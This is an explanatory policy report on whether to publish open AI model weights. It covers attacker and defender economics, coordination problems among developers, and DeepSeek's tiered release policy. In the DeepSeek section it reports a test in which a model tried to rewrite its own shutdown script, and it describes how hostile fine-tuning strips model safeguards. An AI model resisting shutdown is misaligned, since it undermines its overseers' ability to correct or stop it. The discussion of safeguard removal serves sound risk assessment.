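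The hardware to run GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, at home costs $5,000 to $15,000, according to jyn's *a year to fix security*. A person who saved $800 a month would recover that in about 6 to 19 months, before paying for electricity. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier models from a year or less earlier. Attackers benefit too because, as jyn points out, almost anyone with some savings can keep such a model running day and night.

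The privacy benefit of open weights is limited to people who run the model themselves. A closed developer can promise not to read or keep a customer's data, but AI Frontiers calls such promises "parchment guarantees". People who rent access to an open-weight model from a third-party host also rely on a promise, because the host can see what they send.

### Concentration of power

If only a few companies control the most capable AI, they can decide who uses it, for what and at what price. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, considers this the clearest argument for open models, according to the news site Newsroom America (2026). AI Frontiers compares such concentrated control to feudalism, with businesses and public agencies renting their tools from a handful of firms.

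By August 2025, developers had shared over 38,000 models derived from Mistral's models, 140,000 from Meta's Llama and 160,000 from Alibaba's Qwen. Many of these variants are trivial or abandoned, so the counts measure activity better than usefulness, but they show that control over existing models has spread widely.

Releasing a model openly does not spread control over the next one. AI Frontiers concedes that only a few well-funded firms may be able to develop frontier models, and that they may be willing to share them only for a time. Open release therefore does more to protect users from a supplier that raises prices or withdraws a product than to change who decides what future AI can do. It also gives the same tools to governments and criminal groups that want power over others, a harm on the same scale as the benefits.

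### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Supporters of open release often argue that wide access helps defenders more than attackers because there are more defenders. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster. He told reporters that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

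Mozilla's experience gives Delangue some support. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that attackers have had the advantage so far because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. Human experts might take months to find a flaw in a browser. If AI makes every flaw easy to find, defenders can find and repair them first, and the attacker's months of work lose their value. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* shows how many flaws one model could find.

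But this is an argument about the long run, and it assumes that repairs reach users. In the short run, each published repair can also tell attackers where to look. Even after Mozilla's large clean-up, the Epoch AI researchers' attacks on recent versions used a flaw that Mozilla didn't know about. How long users are exposed to an attack based on a repair depends on two delays:

**Exposure = time from publishing a repair to installing it − time to build an attack**

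Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If Mozilla published a repair just after one update and shipped it in the next, users would wait seven days. An attacker who needed two days would have five days to use the flaw, and one who needed 12 hours would have six and a half days. If Mozilla kept the repair private until the update was ready, the exposure would fall to the time people took to install it. Ament and colleagues recommend this, along with faster updates, although they make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence. Keeping repairs private won't always be enough, because Mythos Preview worked out Windows flaws from the finished updates alone.

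The answer is different for each kind of target. The last column of the table is a judgement on the evidence so far.

| Target or task | How fast attackers can act | How fast defenders can act | Who gains more from open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers that update themselves | 12 to 48 hours in tests | Weekly updates | Attackers for now, defenders if repairs ship at once |
| Hospitals and other slow-moving organisations | About a week to change tactics | Much longer | Attackers |
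| Investigating a break-in | A weekend in the Hugging Face case | Hours, with a model ready | Defenders who have prepared |
| Biology | Unclear, limited by skills and materials | Months to years | Attackers, if models help with laboratory work |

Defenders can also get some of these gains without published weights. Z.ai listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects when it announced GLM-5.3 in August, before it released the weights. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws with a model that only approved users could reach. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted access to Mythos. Z.ai argues that such tools should also reach small security teams and volunteer developers. These groups maintain a lot of important software, and an approval programme can easily overlook them. A hosted service open to everyone would also reach many of them,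 but not those who need to keep their data private or whose requests the host refuses.

As jyn argues, the main difficulty for many defenders is now getting fixes onto the machines that need them, rather than finding flaws. A public model does little to speed this up for a hospital that can't switch off its equipment to install an update.

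## Why separate release decisions create a coordination problem

Each of the ten to twenty organisations capable of a near-frontier release, such as Moonshot and Z.ai, decides alone whether to publish its next model. The result affects everyone, including those with no say in the decision, such as a hospital that is slow to install updates. These decisions can turn out badly even when every developer acts sensibly from its own point of view. Developers may ignore effects on other people, the most optimistic developer may in effect decide for all the rest, rivals may push each other into releasing, and a series of small steps may add up to a large one. The right remedy depends on which of these problems is at work.

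### Costs and benefits that fall on others

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses a recall of Volkswagen cars to illustrate why AI companies may spend too little on safety. A car with faulty brakes can injure people who didn't buy it, such as pedestrians. A company has a financial reason to prevent harm to outsiders only if courts, regulators or customers make it pay. Economists call effects on outsiders, good or bad, externalities or spillovers.

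*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) applies this idea to open release. In a simplified version of its model, G is the developer's own gain from publishing, B is the benefit to everyone else, H is the total harm, and s is the share of that harm the developer bears.

**The developer releases if G − sH > 0**

**Release is good for society if G + B − H > 0**

Either condition can hold without the other. The table gives two invented cases, with amounts in millions of dollars, in which the developer pays for 5% of the harm.

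| | A follower seeking users | A leader with a model that sells well |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own gain (G) | 20 | −10 |
| Benefit to others (B) | 30 | 80 |
| Harm (H) | 100 | 30 |
| Developer's result | +15, so it releases | −11.5, so it keeps the model closed |
| Society's result | −50 | +40 |

Commey expects the follower to release a model that does more harm than good when the release wins users, undercuts a competitor's product or sets a technical standard while other people suffer the misuse. The leader withholds a model that would do more good than harm because releasing it would reduce the leader's sales. Closed access protects a company's subscription income and its hold over customers whether or not it makes anyone safer.

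Two other economic models suggest that strong companies tend to publish too little. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), an established developer sells to a business that can later switch to a newcomer. Openness attracts more use at first but also helps the newcomer. If the established developer opens its model fully, it loses the customer even when it matches the newcomer's low price. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) finds that without regulation, and under some ways of sharing revenue, a developer closes its stronger AI models and opens its weaker ones. Google's releases follow that pattern. The models companies withhold are therefore often the most useful, but may also be the most dangerous.

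The developer of an open-weight model probably bears only a small share of the harm. It can't see who misuses a private copy, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is unclear who should be responsible for harm once someone else has modified a model.

The simple model assumes that developers care only about money. Askell and colleagues call this a kind of worst case, since the people at these companies also care about their effect on the world. They expect these motives to almost always favour caution. That is less obvious for open release, because someone who believes in open science may publish a model at a loss and underestimate the harm.

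The size of B and H depends on who could get the same ability elsewhere. If a group finds a substitute at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still lacks one after t years is:

**P(no substitute) = e^(−λt)**

Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers find a substitute for a withheld model at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, which correspond to average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year, 39% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would still have no substitute. Nearly all casual attackers would still be without one, because they have few other ways to get it. On these numbers, withholding a model holds back casual attackers most and sophisticated attackers least, with defenders in between. Commey chose the rates for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

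### The most optimistic developer decides

Even if every developer wants only what is best for society, they can still publish too much. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why, using a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member estimates the value of the step, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is in fact harmful, the group avoids it only if no member overestimates its value enough to act. The more members there are, the more likely it is that at least one will.

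The same thing happens at auctions. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) describes the "winner's curse", in which the winning bidder may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

If p is the chance that one developer wrongly sees a harmful release as beneficial, and N developers judge independently, then:

**P(at least one releases) = 1 − (1 − p)^N**

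Suppose a release is worth −1 to society, and several well-meaning developers each estimate its value. Their estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A developer releases if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. With five developers, the chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%, and with ten it is 82%.

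Bostrom and colleagues give a historical example that also concerns publication. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. The staff of a magazine, *The Progressive*, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Although all four governments had held back, one other group that disagreed was enough to make the mechanism public. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the magazine was wrong to publish.

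The formula assumes that each developer's error is independent of the others'. In practice, developers read the same research and run many of the same tests, so they will share some mistakes. The table shows the chance of a harmful release when none, half or all of the variance in their errors is shared.

| Developers | Independent errors | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
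| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 16% |
| 15 | 93% | 61% | 16% |

If developers share all their errors, extra developers add no risk because they all make the same decision, but a majority vote among them would also be wrong as often as a single developer. If their errors were independent, a majority vote among five developers would approve the harmful release only 3% of the time.

Z.ai's estimate of how far GLM-5.2 trailed closed models was much lower than the US government's, and the true gap is probably somewhere in between. Even experts with access to a model can disagree considerably about what it can do, and they disagree more about how much harm its release would cause.

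Developers can correct for the curse without talking to each other by demanding stronger evidence before they release. If each of five developers releases only when its estimate is above about 0.83, rather than 0, the chance of a harmful release returns to 16%. The higher threshold rarely blocks a clearly good release. If the release's true value is +1, at least one of the five will still publish it more than 98% of the time. But every developer has to follow the rule. If one still releases on any estimate above 0, the chance of the harmful release rises to 27%.

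Developers could also aim for the best results on average, rather than for a return to 16%. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the threshold that achieves this when some releases are good and others bad, with true values spread around zero as widely as the errors. It was 0.54 for two developers and 1 for four.

The best-known objection is that the same argument works against vetoes. If a release worth +1 needs the consent of all five developers, at least one will wrongly block it 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues make this point themselves, with the UN Security Council as an example. Requiring every developer to agree would therefore lead to too few releases instead of too many. A wrong release is worse than a wrong veto, however, because only the release is irreversible.

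Bostrom and colleagues also concede that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them would presumably have objected to the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, argues that such cases are typical, and that people already face such strong pressure to conform that another reason to defer to the group would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the curse may have done good in the past only by offsetting too much deference.

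Even the essay makes an exception for sharing weapons technology. Much of this dispute is therefore about whether a near-frontier model is more like a controversial idea or a weapon. The answer may differ between a model that writes good essays and one that builds working attacks on a browser.

### When rivals react to each other

So far, each developer has decided without considering what the others will do. But a developer that withholds its model may lose users to one that releases its own. A payoff table from game theory can represent this situation. The numbers below are invented scores for how well developer A does, and developer B's scores follow the same pattern.

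| What A does | What B does | A's score in a prisoner's dilemma | A's score in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 6 | 6 |
| Releases | Holds back | 8 | 5 |
| Holds back | Releases | 2 | 2 |
| Releases | Releases | 4 | 4 |

The two games differ only in the score for releasing alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by releasing whatever B does. A scores 8 rather than 6 if B holds back, and 4 rather than 2 if B releases. The same is true for B, so both release and score 4, although each would score 6 if both held back. A promise to hold back doesn't solve this without enforcement, because each developer gains by breaking it. If a developer that broke the promise lost 3 points as a penalty, releasing alone would score 5, and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game.

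In an assurance game, A wants to hold back if B does, because 6 is more than 5. A releases only out of fear that B will. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, holding back is the better choice when:

**6q + 2(1 − q) > 5q + 4(1 − q), or q > 2/3**

A therefore needs to be more than 67% sure of B. A public commitment, an outside inspection or anything else that gives A good reason for that confidence could be enough without a penalty.

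Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation easier: trust (q), a large gain from cooperating together, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain from cheating, and a large shared loss if nobody cooperates. The table shows how these work. For example, if mutual release scored 3 instead of 4 in the assurance game, A would need to be only 50% sure that B would cooperate.

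Larger groups need far more trust. Suppose fifteen developers face the assurance game's scores, and one release by anyone else is as bad for A as fourteen. A then has to be 67% sure that all the others will hold back. If they decide independently, that means being about 97% sure of each one. LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, reached a similar conclusion from a model of how cooperation spreads or dies out in a population. They recommend starting with small groups, where members give up little by cooperating and think the risk of failure is high.

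It isn't clear which model from game theory best describes developers' release decisions. A follower that publishes alone gets the attention of users and the computing capacity of other hosts, as Moonshot did with K3. This looks like a prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer gets a high reward for releasing alone. But Z.ai kept back GLM-5.3's weights for some weeks to finish safety work, although its rivals had made no such promise, which suggests that a short delay hurts a follower less than it would in a prisoner's dilemma. Companies such as Nvidia, which profit when more people run models, may want to publish even if everyone else would hold back, so a promise of mutual restraint offers them little.

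Askell and colleagues also warn that their argument assumes at least a moderate advantage in being first. Companies that arrive later can learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its research. If these benefits are large enough, competition puts less pressure on developers to hurry.

A more serious reply is that coordination can become a cartel, an agreement among companies to limit competition. Firms that fix prices also face a prisoner's dilemma, and the public is better off when they fail to cooperate. The payoff table includes only the developers' payoffs. If users gain 10 points from lower prices and more choice when both companies release, the total is 18, compared with 12 when both hold back. A promise to hold back would then benefit the developers but make society worse off. If release instead causes 10 points of harm, the total is −2, and the same promise benefits society as well.

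This worry is realistic, because K3 is far cheaper to use than Claude Fable, and an agreement to keep models like K3 closed would remove some of the pressure to cut prices. Commey recommends assessing restriction's security benefits separately from the income it protects, and calls a laboratory's own ranking of the options "a poor proxy for the social one". An agreement about a specific, tested danger is therefore easier to defend than a general promise to keep good models closed.

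### A baseline that keeps rising

Developers often justify a release by its low marginal risk. This makes sense for a single decision, since withholding a model does little good if people can download an equivalent. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this process to slowly heating a frog in water, because small increases in risk can eventually add up to a danger that nobody would have accepted at the start.

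CAISI's success formula, in which 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten, illustrates the coordination problem. Suppose the best open-weight model completes a dangerous task 9% of the time, and a rule allows any release that beats the current best by no more than 40 points. Each release then multiplies the odds of success by at most about 1.26.

| Releases | Total gain in points | Chance of completing the task |
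|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9% |
| 1 | 40 | 11% |
| 5 | 200 | 24% |
| 10 | 400 | 50% |
| 15 | 600 | 76% |
| 20 | 800 | 91% |

Every release follows the rule, and none raises the chance by more than six percentage points. If a new model takes the lead every two months, the chance rises from 9% to 50% in twenty months, though no one approved an increase of that size. A fixed limit of 25% would have allowed the first five releases and stopped the sixth, which would have raised the chance to 28%.

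The example assumes that developers always use the full step and that the limit applies to the right ability. It does not depend on bad faith, because two developers that take turns can each truthfully point to the other's last release.

Regulators face a similar problem with medical software, which companies update after approval. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulates a company whose updates alternate between two measures of accuracy. Each update makes the software slightly worse on one measure and improves the other by half as much, so after two updates the software is worse on both. Quality declines steadily if the regulator compares each update only with the latest approved version, but comparing it with every previously approved version limits the decline.

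OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the current baseline when deciding whether to release it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and decided that it would not. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests behind that decision. OpenAI's researchers trained a copy of the larger model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing might. They then compared it with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

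On most of the biology tests, an existing open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities". The true addition was probably smaller, because the researchers didn't give the rival models the same extra training. Still, whatever gpt-oss added became part of the baseline for the next developer.

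OpenAI also used a fixed test. Its safety advisers checked whether the specially trained model reached the level the company calls High, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help in making a known threat. They found that it did not. A developer that applies both tests can't gradually exceed the fixed limit without changing it. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's new release policy also uses the strongest current open-weight model as a reference point. The threshold for DeepSeek's lightest checks will therefore rise each time a stronger open-weight model is released.

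The Chinese developer Z.ai acknowledged the problem in guidance for open-weight developers, published in November with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that small increases can compound even when each release looks acceptable, and advises developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

The main reply is that defences improve too, so a rising baseline is dangerous only when defenders fall behind. The success formula depends only on the difference between a model's ability and the task's difficulty. If defenders make the dangerous task 40 points harder between releases, the chance of success stays at 9% however many models come out. If they make it only 20 points harder, the chance still reaches 50%, but after twenty releases instead of ten. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which models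 releases as a game between attackers and defenders, likewise finds that the outcome depends on the gap between the two sides' models rather than on how capable the models are.

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to keep up. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly after a smaller one happens. Criminals would probably cause some expensive break-ins before causing a collapse, and the break-ins would lead the public to demand restrictions. The essay therefore recommends waiting, partly because campaigning for a ban now would fail.

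According to the essay, the strongest counterargument is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning before a very large one became possible. Waiting for a warning is also a poor plan when the response takes longer than the lag, as developing a vaccine probably would. Restrictions that follow the first serious attack can apply only to later models, since the model that caused it will still be in circulation.

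### Paying many times for the same model

Separate decisions also waste money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and several companies may pay to train models that do nearly the same things. If they keep their weights and methods secret, each has to repeat the others' experiments, including the failed ones.

Suppose ten developers each spend $80 million a year on computing, the low estimate for releasing one near-frontier model a year, for a total of $800 million. About $18 million of each budget goes to the final training run and $62 million to the research around it. If one developer publishes its weights and methods, the other nine could start from its model. If that let them skip the final run and half the research, each would save $49 million, and the group's total would fall to about $360 million.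 The assumption about research is a guess, and it affects the savings more than the final run does because most of the money goes to research.

Companies already achieve some of this saving, as when Moonshot used DeepSeek's methods and Cursor built on a Kimi model. Developers that share only the weights save others less, because others can learn little from them about which experiments failed. A general agreement to keep models closed would raise total spending, because every company that wanted control of a strong model would have to train its own.

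Some repeated work is useful, though, because developers that work separately try different designs, and some of those designs turn out to be better. Having separate models also limits the damage from a flaw in any one of them. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products depend on a few open-weight models, a flaw in one model can cause failures across those products at once. Someone would also have to pay for the first model, and if every developer can use it for free, each has a reason to let someone else train it. Companies that earn money from chips or cloud services may be willing to pay anyway, but this gives a few of them a large influence over what everyone else builds on.

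A published model makes development cheaper, so more organisations can produce strong variants, and each of them then makes its own release decisions. Sharing models therefore reduces wasted spending but increases the number of people who could release one out of misplaced optimism.

### Which facts decide

The unilateralist's curse matters most when developers honestly disagree about the effects of a release. If their positions follow their commercial interests, spillovers are the better explanation, and sharing information won't change many decisions. *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Meta, Hugging Face and more than a hundred others signed a letter supporting open weights. Most of these five sell chips, cloud services or tools that people use with open models. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell access to closed models, but only OpenAI signed. Meta and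 Alibaba have both changed direction on publishing their models, apparently for commercial or political reasons. Interests therefore seem to explain more of these positions than random errors do, but not all of them.

The curse also involves fewer developers than can train a near-frontier model. A release changes what attackers can do only if the model is better at something dangerous than every open-weight model already available, and perhaps a handful of developers have such a model at any moment. If a release would be harmful, with a value of −1, and developers make independent errors, the chance that at least one of them releases is 40% with three developers, compared with 93% with fifteen. But these developers will face the decision again with their next models, so the chance that one of them eventually makes a mistake keeps growing.

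Competition creates a coordination problem if a company gains more by releasing alone than it would if every company held back. Companies could help to answer this by disclosing how many users and how much hosting income a release brought them, and how much they lost by delaying one. The effect of the moving baseline depends on how quickly defences develop compared with how quickly models are released, which differs between browsers, hospitals and vaccines.

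Even if developers agreed perfectly, they would still have to work out whether to publish. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publication with safeguards came out best in 44% of the combinations, early access for defenders followed by publication in 31%, closed access in 18%, and publication with almost no safeguards in 7%. These figures depend on the range of assumptions, so they aren't probabilities. Closed access, for example, was best in 8% of cases with a narrow range and 32% with a wide one.

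Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders would each take to find a substitute, how much harm casual attackers would do with a public model, and how often hosted services block legitimate security work. The assumed benefits of wider access affected the ranking at least as much as the speed at which attackers found substitutes. A developer or government that studied only a model's dangers would therefore lack much of the information it needed to make a decision.

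## How developers decide whether to publish weights

Developers have no common standard for deciding whether to publish a model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Careful developers still follow roughly the same steps. They choose which dangers to test for, test the model in the form an attacker would have, compare it with models already available and add safeguards. Then they decide whether to publish the weights and explain their decision publicly.

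DeepSeek described its procedure in a 12-page policy summary posted on its website on 3 December 2026. By the next day the document was gone from the site, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report that gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may be revising the policy or may have dropped it. Users had saved copies, and several journalists had already described the contents in detail.

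In the summary, DeepSeek restates its commitment to open weights and says that openness is not a risk in itself. It assesses hosted services separately from weights that anyone can download. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that a model DeepSeek approves for hosting doesn't automatically qualify for publication. The summary gives much more detail than DeepSeek used to disclose. In September 2025, Digitimes wrote only that DeepSeek had reportedly finished an evaluation of its models' most serious risks, with no details of its scope or timing.

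### Choosing which dangers to test for

DeepSeek tests for four kinds of danger. It checks whether a model could carry out large-scale cyberattacks, and whether it would make chemical or biological weapons easier to design, obtain, spread or use. It also tests for harmful manipulation, which means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or a few people who make very important decisions. The fourth danger is loss of control, which means that humans can no longer reliably guide, change or shut down a model. DeepSeek includes under this heading behaviours such as a model copying itself, seeking power and resisting changes to its goals (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*).

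The choice of which dangers to test for matters because a developer is unlikely to find a problem it doesn't look for. Z.ai and Concordia AI made a different choice in their November guidance. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of the risks they analyse because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

Concordia's own test gives some reason to include it. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek asked Concordia to evaluate a version of its V4-Pro model, and that Concordia published the results on 25 November. ChinaTechNews reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the host's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. Trying this in a test falls far short of escaping human control, but the 40% figure is the relevant one for a downloaded model.

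Developers also have to decide how broadly to define each danger. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on biological misuse. The US National Academies of Sciences concentrated on specialised tools for designing proteins and other biological parts, and found that these tools couldn't produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, looked mainly at general language models and warned that they were fast approaching expert level in biology. Both organisations agreed that an attacker would still need substantial expertise. A developer that relied on the first report might see little reason to test a language model for biological risk.

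### Testing what people will download

DeepSeek's evaluators ask what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards in a given release channel make the remaining risk acceptable. Liu distinguishes, for example, a model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so from one that does deceive them. This distinction is more useful for a hosted model, because someone who holds the weights can train the tendency into the model.

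If DeepSeek plans to publish a model, it repeats the tests with the hosted service's guardrails switched off. This shows how the downloaded model behaves unmodified, but not how it would behave after fine-tuning, because the refusals trained into the weights remain in place during the tests. None of the press accounts of the policy mentions a test after hostile fine-tuning.

Tse and colleagues consider it necessary to train a copy of the model to misbehave and then test it. Ordinary testing finds only the minimum harm a model could do, because skilled people may be able to make it do more. Testing the retrained copy gives a better idea of the maximum. Removing safeguards also makes a bigger difference in larger models, so ordinary tests become more misleading over time as models grow.

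Tse and colleagues argue that even a developer mainly worried about beginners should consider expert attackers, because one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and repost it for beginners to download. They also want auditors to have full access to the weights and the model's internal values. They recommend that developers repeat the relevant tests whenever the training data, the training methods or the tools a model can use change materially.

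OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss before publishing it in August 2025. The copy its researchers had trained to be dangerous stayed below the level the company calls High. It also scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below High. OpenAI's procedure was stricter in this respect than the one DeepSeek describes, although the hostile training covered only two areas of risk. Shortly before the release, Özcan and colleagues welcomed OpenAI's decision to delay gpt-oss for more safety tests, but noted that the company was following its own framework voluntarily, without outside oversight.

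### Comparing the model with existing ones

DeepSeek bases its decisions mainly on marginal risk. For each danger, the company compares a new model with the strongest open-weight models and with the leading models available only through a hosted service, then places it in one of three tiers. It ignores the model's overall ranking because a model that is mediocre in general may still be the best at something dangerous.

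| Tier | The model's level for a given danger | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety evaluations |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without the host's guardrails, and the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | A red-line analysis that shows a sufficient, documented margin of safety, and the committee's approval |

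For an L2 model, DeepSeek must also consider releasing the weights in stages.

DeepSeek takes its red lines, the outcomes it treats as unacceptable, from a framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The analysis covers where people would run the model, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. 程 reports that DeepSeek records the severity, likelihood and uncertainty of each hazard, the causes of that uncertainty, the release's marginal contribution, and its contribution to the cumulative risk.

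Suppose DeepSeek trains a model called Heron. The table gives invented scores for its capability in each area, where a higher score means the model is more dangerous.

| Danger | Strongest open-weight model | Closed frontier | Heron | Heron's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 70 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 55 | 65 | 50 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 60 | 62 | L3 |
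| Loss of control | 40 | 55 | 38 | L1 |

Heron's low scores in biology and loss of control don't offset its high score in manipulation. One L3 result is enough to keep the weights private unless the red-line analysis finds a sufficient margin. Hosted access is approved separately, so DeepSeek could still offer Heron as a hosted service if filters and monitoring reduced the risk enough.

If the remaining risk from publishing is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). Suppose DeepSeek retrains Heron and the manipulation score falls to 58. Heron is now L2 for manipulation as well as cyberattacks, and the ethics committee can approve publication if it is satisfied with the red-line analysis and the safeguards.

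### Safeguards that stay with the weights

For L2 models, DeepSeek gives priority to safeguards that still work after release, but few safeguards do. A licence can forbid harmful uses, and DeepSeek's terms cover the dangers it tests for. But Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it. A technical safeguard has to be part of the model itself to keep working after release.

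Removing dangerous material from the training data is the most promising method so far. A user can easily undo a model's refusals if it still has the dangerous knowledge, but teaching a model material it never learned takes more data and skill. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted hostile fine-tuning far better than models patched after training, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

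Filtering also has limits. A model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it while it runs, for example through a search tool. Researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities, so a developer may remove the wrong documents.

The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The earlier K3 had scored 33%, so the filtering took away about a sixth of the improvement the new model would otherwise have shown. The filtered model failed twice as many tasks as it would have without filtering, but it was still far better at hacking than K3 and matched Mythos 5 in the British government's tests.

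This modest result isn't surprising, because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot's customers want. Filtering might work better for biological weapons, where an attacker needs more specialised facts, although much of that knowledge is also useful in medicine. Filtering out hacking knowledge also makes a model less useful to defenders, who need to understand attacks to stop them. Even so, 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have announced plans to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models.

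Another approach is to train a model so that its safeguards are hard to remove, ideally taking about as much work as training the model again. Tse and colleagues report that current safeguards typically fail against the full range of changes a downloader can make. Methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge tend to hide it instead, and in several cases light fine-tuning brought it back. Some evaluations have also made these defences look more durable than they were. A developer that relies on such a defence should therefore test it against people who are trying hard to break it.

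Özcan and colleagues also mention Deep-Lock, an early-stage method that might encrypt a model's weights so that only people with a key can modify them. If it worked, it would prevent hostile fine-tuning, but it would also stop a hospital or factory from adapting the model without permission. The developer would have to decide who gets a key, much as it now decides who may use a hosted service.

Modular training might avoid some of this trade-off. The developer would try to confine dangerous knowledge to a separate part of the model during training, delete that part before publishing the weights, and keep the complete model for approved users of a hosted service. One training run would produce both versions. The method helps only if the knowledge stays in the deleted part and the remaining model can't easily relearn it. Developers would have to check both conditions with the same hostile fine-tuning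 tests.

### Deciding, and giving reasons

At DeepSeek, an ethics committee decides whether to publish an L2 or L3 model. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts. It also oversees the policy itself and receives reports of serious incidents. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy keeps the staff who run safety evaluations independent of those who manage releases.

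DeepSeek promises to publish a model card, a short document describing the model, with every general-purpose model it releases. The card must confirm that the company evaluated the model under the policy, list the dangers the evaluation covered, summarise the results, including those of outside testers, and give the reasons for the release. But the company doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model, so outsiders will have the least evidence about the models that most need scrutiny. DeepSeek might reasonably withhold details that would help an attacker, but it could show the complete analysis to an independent reviewer.

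After release, DeepSeek will follow public reports and research about the model and take complaints through a contact address. It can't see how people use private copies. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect signs, such as the kinds of abuse seen on similar hosted models and the altered versions people post publicly. These might reveal a common type of misuse, but would rarely identify the person responsible.

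### How well DeepSeek's rules would work

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits, according to ChinaTechNews. This has some advantages, because developers can tune a model to a well-known benchmark and a fixed pass mark soon becomes outdated. An expert can also consider things that a score doesn't show, such as whether a model cheated to get its answers.

However, outsiders can't tell what margin counts as "sufficient", or how sure DeepSeek must be that a model belongs in a lower tier. The retrained Heron scores 58 for manipulation, two points below the closed frontier. If the standard error of that score is three points, there is about a 25% chance that Heron is at or above the frontier. A committee could say it had followed the policy whether it went by the best estimate and called Heron L2, or required 95% confidence, which would take a score of about 55 or less,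 and called it L3.

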